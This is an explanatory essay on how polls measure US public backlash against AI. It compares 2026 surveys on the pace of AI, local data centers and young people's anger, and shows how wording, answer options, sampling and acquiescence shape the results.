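# Measuring Public Backlash Against AI: Question Wording, Careless Respondents and Insincere Answers

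## What is a backlash against AI, and how does a poll measure it?

A backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is a public turn against the technology. It can take the form of negative feelings, worry, calls for restrictions, or action. Most of what we know about its size comes from opinion polls.

Two American polls in the autumn of 2026 found public opinion leaning against AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults in late September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast while 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Two weeks later Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Two-thirds opposed building new data centers,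 the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Each of these figures is what pollsters call a topline, the share of all respondents who gave a particular answer.

### Five kinds of backlash

These toplines measure different things, and the single word "backlash" hides the differences. It covers at least five.

Negative feeling is the vaguest of these. In June 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling institute, asked whether the spread of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited. Fifty-two percent said more concerned and 9% said more excited. Roser (2026) compared these figures with four other polls in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. The polling firm YouGov (2026) instead let people tick any number of feelings from a list, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". The Ipsos question about society also measures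 negative feeling, since a respondent can answer it without thinking of a particular harm.

How much people worry about AI's risks depends heavily on which harm they are asked about. In the Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of many lost jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction.

Support for restrictions concerns what governments should do, or make companies do. Two-thirds of the Ipsos respondents said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies. This support has limits. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. AP-NORC's question about speed is a borderline case, because a person can think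 AI is moving too fast and not want a law about it.

Pollsters measure willingness to act by asking respondents whether they would sign a petition, speak at a hearing on a data center, give up a product, or choose a candidate because of AI. Each of these requires more of a person than holding an opinion.

Finally, a poll can measure approval of illegal or violent acts, such as sabotaging a data center or hurting an executive. The 2026 attacks on people linked to AI have made this urgent to measure. Approval is a judgment about what other people do, so someone may approve of an attack but never consider carrying one out.

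People who show a stronger form of backlash do not always show the weaker ones. Some people like a technology and want rules for it, as they do with cars. Republicans in the Ipsos poll leaned slightly towards calling AI good for society (51% to 47%), yet 54% of them wanted more regulation and 58% opposed a data center in their own community. Among all adults, 57% called AI bad and about 66% wanted more regulation, so at least about 9% wanted more regulation without calling AI bad.

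The kinds of backlash also change separately over time. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) compared surveys four months apart. Opposition to a data center near the respondent's home rose 12 points to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed level at 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it stayed level at 68%. Using the data center figure to measure feeling about AI in general would have wrongly shown a sharp rise in opposition.

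Whether people who want a restriction act on that view depends partly on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 60% wanted more regulation of AI, but few ranked AI among their top issues. Wanting a restriction is even further from supporting violence. A finding that 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast is consistent with either one in a thousand or one in ten approving of attacks. Small differences in that share matter a great deal, because 1% of American adults is more than two and a half million people.

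### Who answers

A pollster interviews one or two thousand people and treats them as representative of the country. How representative they are depends first on how they came to be in the sample.

To build a probability panel, a pollster picks households at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population and invites them to join a group that answers surveys regularly, which nobody can volunteer for. AP-NORC uses a panel of this kind, called AmeriSpeak, and its *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how one July poll was conducted. NORC, the research institute, draws households from a list that covers about 97% of those in the US and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and personal visit. For each survey, it then draws panel members at random. In July, 1,165 people completed the interview in English or Spanish, 1,112 of them online and 53 by telephone.

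A probability poll starts with a random sample of the country, but only a small share of the people selected agree to take part. About 24.9% of selected households joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members NORC invited completed the July survey. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%.

An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, usually for small payments. It is cheap and fast, but no one knows what chance any given American had of being in it. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared six online surveys, three from opt-in sources and three from probability-based panels, against 28 benchmarks, which are facts about the population for which good outside figures exist. The probability-based panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Opt-in errors were especially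 large for Hispanic adults and adults under 30, which matters when an opt-in poll reports that young people are the angriest about AI.

Verasight, a survey company with a commercial stake in the question, criticizes probability sampling. It points to a probability-based election poll that overstated Joe Biden's vote share by more than 16 points a little over two weeks before the vote. It also cites an analysis of 355 surveys from the last two months of the 2020 campaign, in which those with probability samples had an average raw error of 6%. The criticism is partly fair, because random selection prevents people from adding themselves to a sample but doesn't solve the problem of people who refuse to take part. Probability panels still did better in Pew's benchmark test, and ABC News requires probability samples for nearly all the polls it reports.

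### Weighting

After the interviews, the pollster compares the sample with the population and corrects mismatches by counting some respondents more than others. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. The Argument, a magazine that polls registered voters, also weights by combinations of traits, such as race by education, according to its *How our surveys work*.

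Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample. Each of them then gets a weight of 2, and everyone else a weight of 0.89, which is 80 divided by 90. Suppose also that 65% of adults under 30 and 54% of everyone else call AI bad for society, which is close to what Ipsos found. The overall share is then 55.1% before weighting and 56.2% after. Even a serious shortage of young people changes the result by only about a point, because the two age groups do not differ much on the question.

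Weighting works only if the young people who answered have similar views to those who did not. If the people who most dislike technology also avoid online surveys, weighting by age or education will not correct for their absence.

### What a respondent does

Survey researchers usually divide answering into four stages: a person understands the question, recalls something relevant, forms a judgment and picks an option. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, illustrated recall and judgment when he talked to the Associated Press for the story that became Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He worried most about losing his job, pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and brought up the film *Terminator*. Another respondent might hear "artificial intelligence", think of a chatbot that helps with homework and answer the same question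 about a different thing. Many people have no settled opinion on the pace of AI and form one in the few seconds before they click.

The answer options also affect the results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% said "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, which leaves almost nobody outside those three answers. The share who objected to the pace was nearly the same in both polls, so people who would have told Pew they were unsure probably mostly chose "about right" or "too slow" in AP-NORC's.

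A respondent who doesn't read the questions skips straight to the last stage. AP-NORC removed 83 interviews from its July poll because the respondents had left at least half the questions blank, finished in under a third of the median time or given the same answer to every question within each grid.

### The margin of sampling error

Two random samples from the same population will differ a little by luck. The margin of sampling error says how big that luck is likely to be. If a pollster repeated a poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95 results in 100 would land within the margin of the figure that the same questions would produce if everyone in the country answered them. The formula is

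margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n ) × √(design effect)

where *p* is the share giving an answer, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that goes with 95 in 100. The design effect measures how much precision the poll loses through weighting and other departures from a simple random draw. Without any loss it equals 1.

If 1,000 respondents split evenly, *p* is 0.5. Then 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 is 0.00025, and its square root is 0.0158. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.031, or plus or minus 3.1 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents.

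Real margins are wider. In the weighting example above, the design effect is the average of the squared weights, about 1.11. NORC's panel surveys have larger design effects. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* gives a design effect of 1.81 for 1,144 respondents, and the formula then gives a margin of 3.9 points, which matches the one NORC printed. With that design effect, a poll of 1,000 has a margin of 4.2 points.

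This explains why the two autumn polls reported different margins of error for samples of similar size. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) gave a margin of 2 points for 2,545 people, and AP-NORC gave 2.9 points for 2,140. AP-NORC's margin implies a design effect of nearly 1.9, so its 2,140 interviews give about as much precision as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

A poll's margin of error is larger for subgroups than for the full sample. In AP-NORC's July poll, it was 3.7 points overall but 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents. The margin is also larger for a change between two surveys than for either survey alone. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the spring survey of 1,330 adults, had a design effect of 1.68, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points. If the summer survey's margin was similar, a change between the two has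 to exceed roughly 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 12-point rise in opposition to local data centers is well above that.

The margin of error accounts only for sampling error. It leaves out errors caused by households missing from the list, people who declined to answer, the wording of the question, and respondents who misread it, hurried or lied. AP-NORC warns that sampling error is "only one of many potential sources of error". Some opt-in pollsters also publish a margin of error, although they don't draw their samples at random.

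### Common and rare attitudes

Polls measure widely held attitudes well. Pew and AP-NORC used different panels and answer options and polled seven months apart, yet their results on whether AI is moving too fast were within a point of each other. Roser's five probability polls each used a different question, and in every one more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

Mistaken answers can greatly inflate estimates of rare attitudes, even when they barely change estimates of common ones. Suppose a poll asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, and 2% of them pick the wrong answer, whatever their real view. If 570 people truly think AI is bad for society, about 11 of them will say otherwise and about 9 of the other 430 will wrongly say that it is bad. These errors nearly cancel, so the result is 56.7% instead of 57%. But if only 10 people approve of violence, almost none of them will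 answer wrongly, while about 20 of the other 990 will say yes by mistake. The result is 3% instead of 1%, and two out of three people who appear to approve do not.

The margin of sampling error does not account for this. For an estimate of 3% from 1,000 respondents, the margin is about 1.1 points, so the true figure of 1% falls outside the range.

Something similar happened in a real opt-in survey, Roser notes. One in five respondents under 30 agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its probability panel, and some of those answers may also have been mistakes.

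## Why do polls on the same AI question disagree?

Pew and AP-NORC came within a point of each other on the pace of AI, but polls on data centers have differed far more. Seven polls in 2026 covered much the same question, whether people would accept a new data center near where they live, and the share who said no ranged from 34% to 75%. Those two figures come from samples of 6,872 and 2,045 people, so sampling error cannot explain the 41-point gap. The gap must come from what the pollsters asked, which answers they offered and whom they reached.

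### Seven polls on a local data center

The highest figure is from the energy news site Heatmap, whose pollster, Embold Research, texted registered voters a link to the survey. Three-quarters of respondents would oppose a data center near where they live, and more than 60% would do so strongly (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). In March, Gallup found 71% against and 27% in favor (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). SurveyMonkey's poll for the elections company Decision Desk found 69% opposed (TechRadar, *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*, 2026). Researchers at the University of Virginia found 65% opposed (National Security Institute, *Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026).

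Public First, a London polling firm, ran two of the polls that found lower opposition. Its July poll for Politico found 41% against and 24% in favor, according to BTW Media. It ran the other for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose president wants America to build more data centers. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports 46% opposed and 26% in support. Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI labs, found the lowest opposition in its May poll, where 34% opposed a data center near their home and 38% supported one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.

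| Poll (2026) | Respondents | Place named in the question | Answers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2–18 | Adults nationwide | "in your area", to support AI | Strongly or somewhat favor, somewhat or strongly oppose; about 2% gave none of these | 71% oppose, 27% favor | Jones |
| Milltown Partners, May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters from online panels | Near the respondent's home | 28% took neither side | 34% oppose, 38% support | Axios |
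| University of Virginia, June | About 3,200 adults | "in your local area", to support AI | The same four as Gallup plus "No Opinion", which about 17% chose | 65% oppose, under 20% favor | National Security Institute |
| Politico/Public First, July | Americans | Within three miles of home | 35% took neither side | 41% oppose, 24% support | BTW Media |
| ITIF/Public First, August 8–12 | 2,007 adults online | "in your community", as one of ten projects | 28% took neither side | 46% oppose, 26% support | ITIF |
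| Heatmap/Embold, August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters, by text message and web | Near where the respondent lives | Degrees of support and opposition | 75% oppose | NationofChange |
| Decision Desk/SurveyMonkey | Americans | Near the respondent's home | Degrees of opposition | 69% oppose, 45% strongly | TechRadar |

The Decision Desk poll deserves the least weight in any comparison, because TechRadar gives neither its wording nor its sample size.

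Polls differ partly because opposition rose during the year. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found 28% opposed in January and 50% in October. But timing cannot explain the largest gaps. Heatmap and ITIF polled in the same week of August and found 75% and 46% opposed, respectively. Milltown found 34% in May, while Heatmap's spring survey, covered in Gizmodo's *Americans are starting to really hate data centers*, found 71%.

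### Room to take no side

Gallup gave respondents two answers in favor of a data center and two against, and nearly everyone picked one. The University of Virginia poll used almost the same wording but added "No Opinion". Opposition was 6 points lower than in Gallup's poll, and support was about 10 points lower. People without strong views apparently lean towards accepting a data center when they have to choose.

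Another result from ITIF's poll supports this. Public First also asked whether a piece of nearby land with no other possible use should stay empty or become a data center. Forty-nine percent preferred empty land and 33% preferred the data center. Compared with the ordinary question, the share who didn't take a side was 10 points lower, support was 7 points higher and opposition was 3 points higher.

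We can set this effect aside by counting only the respondents who took a side. Among them, the share opposed was 72% for Gallup (71 out of 98), about 79% for the University of Virginia, 64% for ITIF, 63% for Politico's July poll and 47% for Milltown. The gap between Gallup and ITIF shrinks from 25 points to 8, but Milltown is still far below the others.

The calculation is rough because it assumes that people without a view would split as the others did, and the evidence above suggests they would not. A middle option also doesn't always produce low opposition. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 25% said they neither supported nor opposed local data centers, close to ITIF's 28%, yet 61% were opposed. In a December 2025 Caltech survey, more than a quarter answered "Not Sure" and more than 60% were still opposed. Answer options therefore explain only part of the gap between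 Gallup and Public First.

### How near is "near"?

People object more to data centers closer to home. In April, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about three locations (*Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, 2026). About 53% opposed building data centers across the country, 65% opposed building them in their local area, and 73% to 74% opposed building one on property near their own home. Support fell from roughly 36% for building across the country to 17% or 18% for building near home. Because the same people answered all three questions in the same survey, differences in sample or date can't explain the 20-point rise in opposition.

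Distance is therefore the cause that is easiest to isolate in the data, but it makes the disagreement harder to explain. Politico specified three miles and Milltown asked about the respondent's home, which should have made their figures higher than Gallup's for "your area". Instead, they were 30 and 37 points lower. If all the pollsters had named the same distance, the gaps would probably have been wider.

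Most pollsters let respondents decide what "near" means. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, cites Pew's estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center. In Milltown's survey, only 23% thought there was or might be one near their home, including 8% who were sure. Presumably some of the remaining respondents don't know they live within five miles of one, and others don't consider that distance near.

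### Other projects and earlier questions

Respondents may judge a data center against whatever they were just thinking about. ITIF's poll asked about ten kinds of local development. Support was highest for new housing, at 58%, and lowest for a data center, with a warehouse at 44% and a power plant at 35%. A respondent might rate the data center lower after comparing it with a train station, or higher after comparing it with a power plant.

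An earlier pair of polls shows how large the effect could be. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 people for Harvard and MIT researchers about data centers along with car factories, online-shopping warehouses and petrochemical plants. About 40% supported a local data center and 32% opposed it, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). A month later, Caltech's survey found opposition above 60%. YouGov recruited both samples, so recruitment is unlikely to explain the difference. Caltech's survey left out the petrochemical plant, asked about a "hyperscale" data center, and first gave people a short description of it, which for some included how much electricity it would use. Any of these changes could have raised opposition.

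Gallup's comparison is easier to interpret. Its March survey also asked about a local nuclear power plant, and 53% of respondents were opposed, 18 points fewer than for a data center. Because the questions had parallel wording and went to the same sample, the difference reflects people's views of the two facilities. The University of Virginia team ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. According to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but judged data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

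Earlier questions can affect answers in the same way as a list. Someone who has just been asked about bioweapons and runaway machines may view a data center more negatively than someone who has been asked about jobs. Even one introductory sentence may matter. In June Rasmussen Reports told likely voters that the industry was building data centers "needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems", then asked whether they would support one in their community (*Questions*, 2026). Its November survey found 57% opposed and 35% in support (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). That is more support than in any other poll from June onwards with a support figure given above. The word "needed" might have raised support, if Rasmussen kept the introduction. So might the sample, which consisted of likely voters who answered by telephone or online. Only a poll that varied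 the introduction at random could separate the two effects.

### Reasons from a list and reasons in people's own words

Polls also differ on why people object, most likely because of the form of the question. Bove reports that 67% of voters in Milltown's poll pointed to rising energy bills. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, 18% mentioned energy use, 18% mentioned water, and about one in five mentioned economic costs of any kind, including utility bills.

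People who see energy bills on a list of concerns recognize the worry and tick it, while people asked an open question give only the one or two reasons that occur to them first. So a list overstates how many people have a concern on their minds, and an open question understates how many share it.

The Harvard and MIT researchers avoided both problems by looking at which beliefs went along with support or opposition across respondents, rather than relying on the reasons people gave. Two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise local electricity prices, but worries about the community's quality of life counted for twice as much in explaining support (Salata Institute, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, 2026). A politician who read only Milltown's figure would concentrate on electricity bills and might not address the main objection.

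### Who took part

Whether a poll samples all adults or only registered voters explains little, since Heatmap and Milltown both polled registered voters and got the highest and lowest figures of the year. The political mix of a sample also explains little. In Politico's July poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a nearby data center, against 33% of Donald Trump's voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). At those rates, a sample with ten points too many Harris voters and ten too few Trump voters would overstate opposition by only 2 points. Gallup found no meaningful differences by age, race, education or income. The South and Midwest were more hostile than the West, by 12 or 13 points. Milltown interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, North Carolina, Michigan and California, but three of those states are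 in the South, so the extra interviews are a poor explanation for its low figure.

Even after weighting, a sample could be unrepresentative within each of these groups. For example, people who follow a link in a pollster's text message may care more about politics, or be angrier, than members of online panels.

Results cluster by firm. Embold is the research arm of Change Research, and the two companies' three polls from spring to August gave nearly the same figures for a data center near the home, 71% to 75%. Public First's two summer polls gave 41% and 46%. A steady difference between one pollster's results and those of others on the same subject is called a house effect. Each firm has its own way of finding people, answer options and wording habits. Because all of these differ between firms at once, outsiders cannot tell which is responsible for the gap.

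In Milltown's poll, more people also supported a nearby data center than opposed one, yet 49% backed a moratorium, a temporary ban on building new ones, and only 16% were against it. Even if all of the 34% who opposed a nearby data center backed the moratorium, at least 15% of voters wanted to halt construction but did not object to a data center near home. These positions may be consistent, since respondents give up nothing by backing a pause, and someone may want answers about water and electricity before deciding. ITIF's poll has a similar pattern. Approval of a permanent statewide ban exceeded disapproval by 20 points, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds*, although fewer than half of the respondents opposed a data center in their own community.

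### Naming AI in the question

A pollster can avoid most of these difficulties with a split-sample test, which gives random halves of one sample different versions of a question. Both halves come from the same source in the same week, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording.

Change Research tested two descriptions of data centers in its April survey. One said they power technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", and the other said they store information and process data, without mentioning AI. When the question mentioned AI, 35% of voters supported building data centers nationally and 55% opposed it. When it didn't, 37% supported it and 51% opposed it. If each version went to half of the voters, the margin of error on a difference between them is about 4 points, so the 4-point rise in opposition is about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The wording made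 almost no difference to opinions on data centers in the local area or near the home.

That seems to conflict with ITIF's poll, where the purpose of the data center mattered a good deal. When asked about building more data centers in America, 42% supported those for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed them. For data centers used to train AI models, support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 33%. Among people planning to vote Democratic, net support fell from +14 points to −12. Office space for an AI laboratory was also less popular than data centers for banking, though offices in general were fairly popular.

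The two results fit together if most people already assume that a data center is for AI. Mentioning AI then tells them nothing new, but mentioning banking replaces that assumption. Change Research's neutral version left voters free to assume AI. The ITIF figures are weaker evidence in one respect, because people could compare the uses side by side, which would exaggerate the differences. According to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, views of data centers also swung noticeably in an early 2026 Politico poll when the question linked them to President Trump.

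Facts about the building seem to matter less. Caltech researchers randomly split their sample into thirds and showed each a different description. One compared the building's electricity use to that of 100,000 homes or an aluminium smelter, but opposition hardly differed between the groups.

### Adding guardrails

The largest wording effect of the year comes from a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that polls the public on AI. When the choice was between no data center in their community and one with no AI-specific regulation, 57% chose no data center and 21% would allow one. When the data center came with "AI guardrails", 38% chose no data center and 47% would allow one. The institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) presents the 19-point drop as evidence that opposition depends less on the data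 centers themselves than on whether they come with rules.

The drop is far too big to be due to chance. But the full wording, in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), shows that several things changed at once. The guardrails "could include" rules on safety, security and transparency, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers such as retraining. A voter worried about losing a job and a voter worried about bioweapons could both pick that option. None of the listed guardrails deals with water, noise or electricity, which the opponents Gallup polled mentioned most.

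The option without guardrails also bundled several positions together. Voters who chose it had to accept the data center, no new regulation of AI companies, and users being responsible for illegal uses. People who would welcome a data center but want AI regulated had no way to say so, and some of them probably ended up in the 57%. The true effect of adding guardrails to an ordinary data center could therefore be much smaller than 19 points. The data center questions also came after 22 others about AI, many of them on cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control, which would make safety rules look more valuable.

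The institute also overstated how far the two parties agree. It claimed in its release that majorities in both parties, 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans, would accept a local data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a third choice, which offered voters a data center with or without guardrails but no option to reject both. When voters could choose no data center, Democrats split evenly, with 44% accepting the data center with guardrails and 44% choosing none. Republicans preferred the data center with guardrails to none by 54% to 29%.

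The institute has an interest in AI safety, and it designed, ran and publicized the poll itself, including deciding what went into the bundle. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. A climate group got a similar result with a different condition. Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* (2026) reports that voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by a margin of 25 points. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would make them say they did. The median answer was $10,000, although 22% would accept only more than $1 million. Many opponents will evidently change their answer if the offer improves. To show that AI safety rules in particular persuade them, a pollster would have to test the rules against other attractive conditions, one at a time.

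### The tendency to agree

In its survey, the AI Policy Institute also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with three plain statements. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Eighty-four percent agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

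Part of such high figures is probably due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Agreeing is polite, and it is easier than thinking of an objection. Pollsters can measure acquiescence by giving half of a sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 60% of one half agree that AI does more good than harm, and 50% of the other half agree that it does more harm than good. The two figures add up to 110%, so at least 10% of people would have agreed with both statements. Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser, two survey researchers, reviewed experiments of this kind on other subjects and put the average effect at about 10 percentage points.

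The institute did not ask reversed versions, so the size of the effect in its survey is unknown. Taking 10 points off would still leave all three statements with more than 70% agreement. On eight policy questions in the same survey, where voters read an argument from each side before answering, support ran from 55% to 71%. The policies were different and the opposing arguments probably changed some minds, so the difference does not measure acquiescence. Still, it suggests that 84% agreement with a one-sided statement and 65% support on a two-sided question may reflect much the same level of public support.

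Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, can inflate approval of AI as easily as fear of it. It matters less for the seven data center polls, since "favor or oppose" includes both options.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

In 2025, two polling organizations seemed to contradict each other about Americans' views of AI. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about it, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos found that 42% thought its benefits outweighed its drawbacks, while 41% thought the reverse. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, tried to find out why the results differed.

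Pew asked about emotions, while Ipsos asked people to judge the statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence" have more benefits than drawbacks. A person can find a navigation app useful and still be nervous about where the technology is going. On October 30, 2025, Second Raven asked 500 American adults about the Ipsos statement, and 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of.

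Most respondents were thinking of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Others thought of virtual assistants, search engines, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some of a future technology unlike anything they used. Supporters and critics differed, though, in whose benefits and drawbacks they had considered. Most people had thought only about effects on individuals, such as saving time at work. Of these, 62% agreed that the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had thought at least partly about society, including lost jobs, surveillance and profits going to big companies. Only 31% of them agreed, and 39% disagreed. Across both groups, about 51% agreed and 20% disagreed, which matches the overall result.

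Ipsos's phrase "products and services" may make people think of their own phones, while Pew's question may let them think about everyone's future. If so, both polls can be accurate.

However, Second Raven goes too far in concluding that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. It did not assign anyone to think about society. People who already dislike AI may be quicker to bring up lost jobs, and people asked to explain an answer tend to find reasons that fit it. A split-sample test could settle this by asking half of the respondents about benefits to themselves and half about benefits to the country. The interviews also don't explain why only 20% of Second Raven's respondents disagreed with Ipsos's statement, against 41% in the Ipsos poll. The two polls must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the answer options or in who took part.

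### Comparing countries

All these difficulties grow when a poll covers several countries. Public First asked people in 15 large countries about building more AI data centers, and Americans were the least supportive, with 26% in favor, compared with about 30% in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans really don’t want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026). Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment".

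Answers to the same questionnaire can mean different things in different countries. People in some countries readily choose the ends of a scale, while people in others prefer the middle. The tendency to agree also varies. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries mildly like the idea of a data center. If a quarter of those people in one country habitually choose "neither", measured support there will be 30%, a 10-point gap even though opinion is the same in both countries. The gap between the United States and the three European countries is smaller than that, at about 4 points.

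Researchers can correct for differences in the standards people use by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary people or situations. Gary King and colleagues used this method in a study of political influence in China and Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexicans rated theirs, although Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Both groups also rated the same short descriptions of fictional citizens. Chinese respondents used a much lower standard for having a say, and after the correction Mexicans' ratings were higher. A pollster could do the same for data centers by describing one project, with a stated size and water use, and comparing how people in each country rate it.

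Answering habits alone probably can't explain the 48-point difference between Nigeria and the United States. If Public First polled the 15 countries online, as it did for ITIF, its Nigerian sample would lean towards people with good internet access, who are likely to be younger, richer and more urban than Nigerians overall. Respondents may also have pictured different things, because Americans in 2026 had seen months of local protests about data centers, while Nigerians may have thought mainly of faster internet and jobs. The poll supports the claim that Americans are much less keen than Nigerians or Indians, but the results are too close to show whether Americans are less keen than the British, Germans and French.

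## What do answers about anger and worry measure?

Early in 2026, 31% of Gen Z Americans (aged 14 to 29) agreed that AI makes them angry, up from 22% in 2025, according to Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026). Polls of adults have found that much larger shares worry about AI, even about it wiping out humanity. These percentages show how many people have a feeling, but little about how strong it is or how much it matters to them compared with their other concerns.

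### Anger among the young

Gallup surveyed 1,572 people online through its probability panel, reaching the youngest through parents who are panel members. Respondents rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence makes me anxious" on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Forty-nine percent agreed that AI makes them curious, 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited and 18% hopeful. Those shares add up to 162%, so many people agreed with more than one statement. The survey was about generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, so most respondents probably had chatbots in mind.

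The nine-point rise in anger is too large to be chance, given the margin of error of 3.6 points. Acquiescence can't explain it either, because it would have raised positive feelings too. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports that excitement fell from 36% to 22% and hope from 27% to 18%, while anxiety hardly changed.

Among people who never use AI, 59% feel angry about it, compared with 18% of daily users. Non-users make up 19% of the age group, so they account for about 11 of the 31 points, or more than a third. Daily users were about as angry as the year before, and young people used AI about as often as in 2025, so most of the rise must have come from the 78% who use AI less than daily. Their anger would have gone up by 11 or 12 points. The sample contained only about 350 daily users, though, so Gallup could have missed a small rise among them. These figures could mean that anger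 keeps people away from AI, or that people who don't use it hear mostly about its harms.

It is also unclear what the anger is about. Zach Hrynowski, a Gallup researcher, suggests that AI is worsening the prospects of entry-level workers, according to Axios. Among young people with jobs, the share who think AI's risks at work outweigh its benefits rose from 37% to 48% in Gallup's figures, which fits his suggestion. But 695 of the 1,572 respondents were 14 to 18 years old, and few of them can have looked for a first full-time job. School is another possible cause, because eight in ten of all respondents thought AI tools were likely to make learning harder.

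### How strong is the feeling?

Gallup's 31% combines "agree" and "strongly agree", so a student annoyed by a clumsy homework tool counts the same as an illustrator who has lost her income to an image generator.

A list of feelings to tick gives even less information about strength. YouGov's list has ten feelings, and "angry" is not among them. An angry person can tick "concerned", "scared" (which 23% of respondents ticked in spring 2026) or nothing at all, so the list cannot confirm or contradict Gallup's finding. It also cannot show changes in strength. The shares who ticked "cautious" and "concerned" were exactly the same in March 2025 and a year later. Feelings may not have changed, but a person whose mild concern had turned into dread would have ticked the same box both times. A tick list can show how many people recognize a feeling in themselves and which feelings go together.

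Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. This measures the balance between two feelings, so someone who is slightly more concerned than excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified. Still, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults has kept rising on this question. That makes Gallup's trend more believable, since the two organizations used different panels and wording.

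When small changes in a question move the answers a lot, it is a sign that people's feelings are weak. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, contains two questions about optimism. In one, 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were not sure. In the other, 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. Pessimism was almost the same in both, while optimism more than doubled. The questions differ in wording and perhaps in sample, but the pattern suggests that many of the optimists had no firm view, while the pessimists' views were firmer.

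Pollsters who want to know how strongly people feel have to ask directly, for example by asking angry people how angry they are on a scale from "a little" to "extremely", and how often they have felt angry in the past month.

### Four questions about extinction

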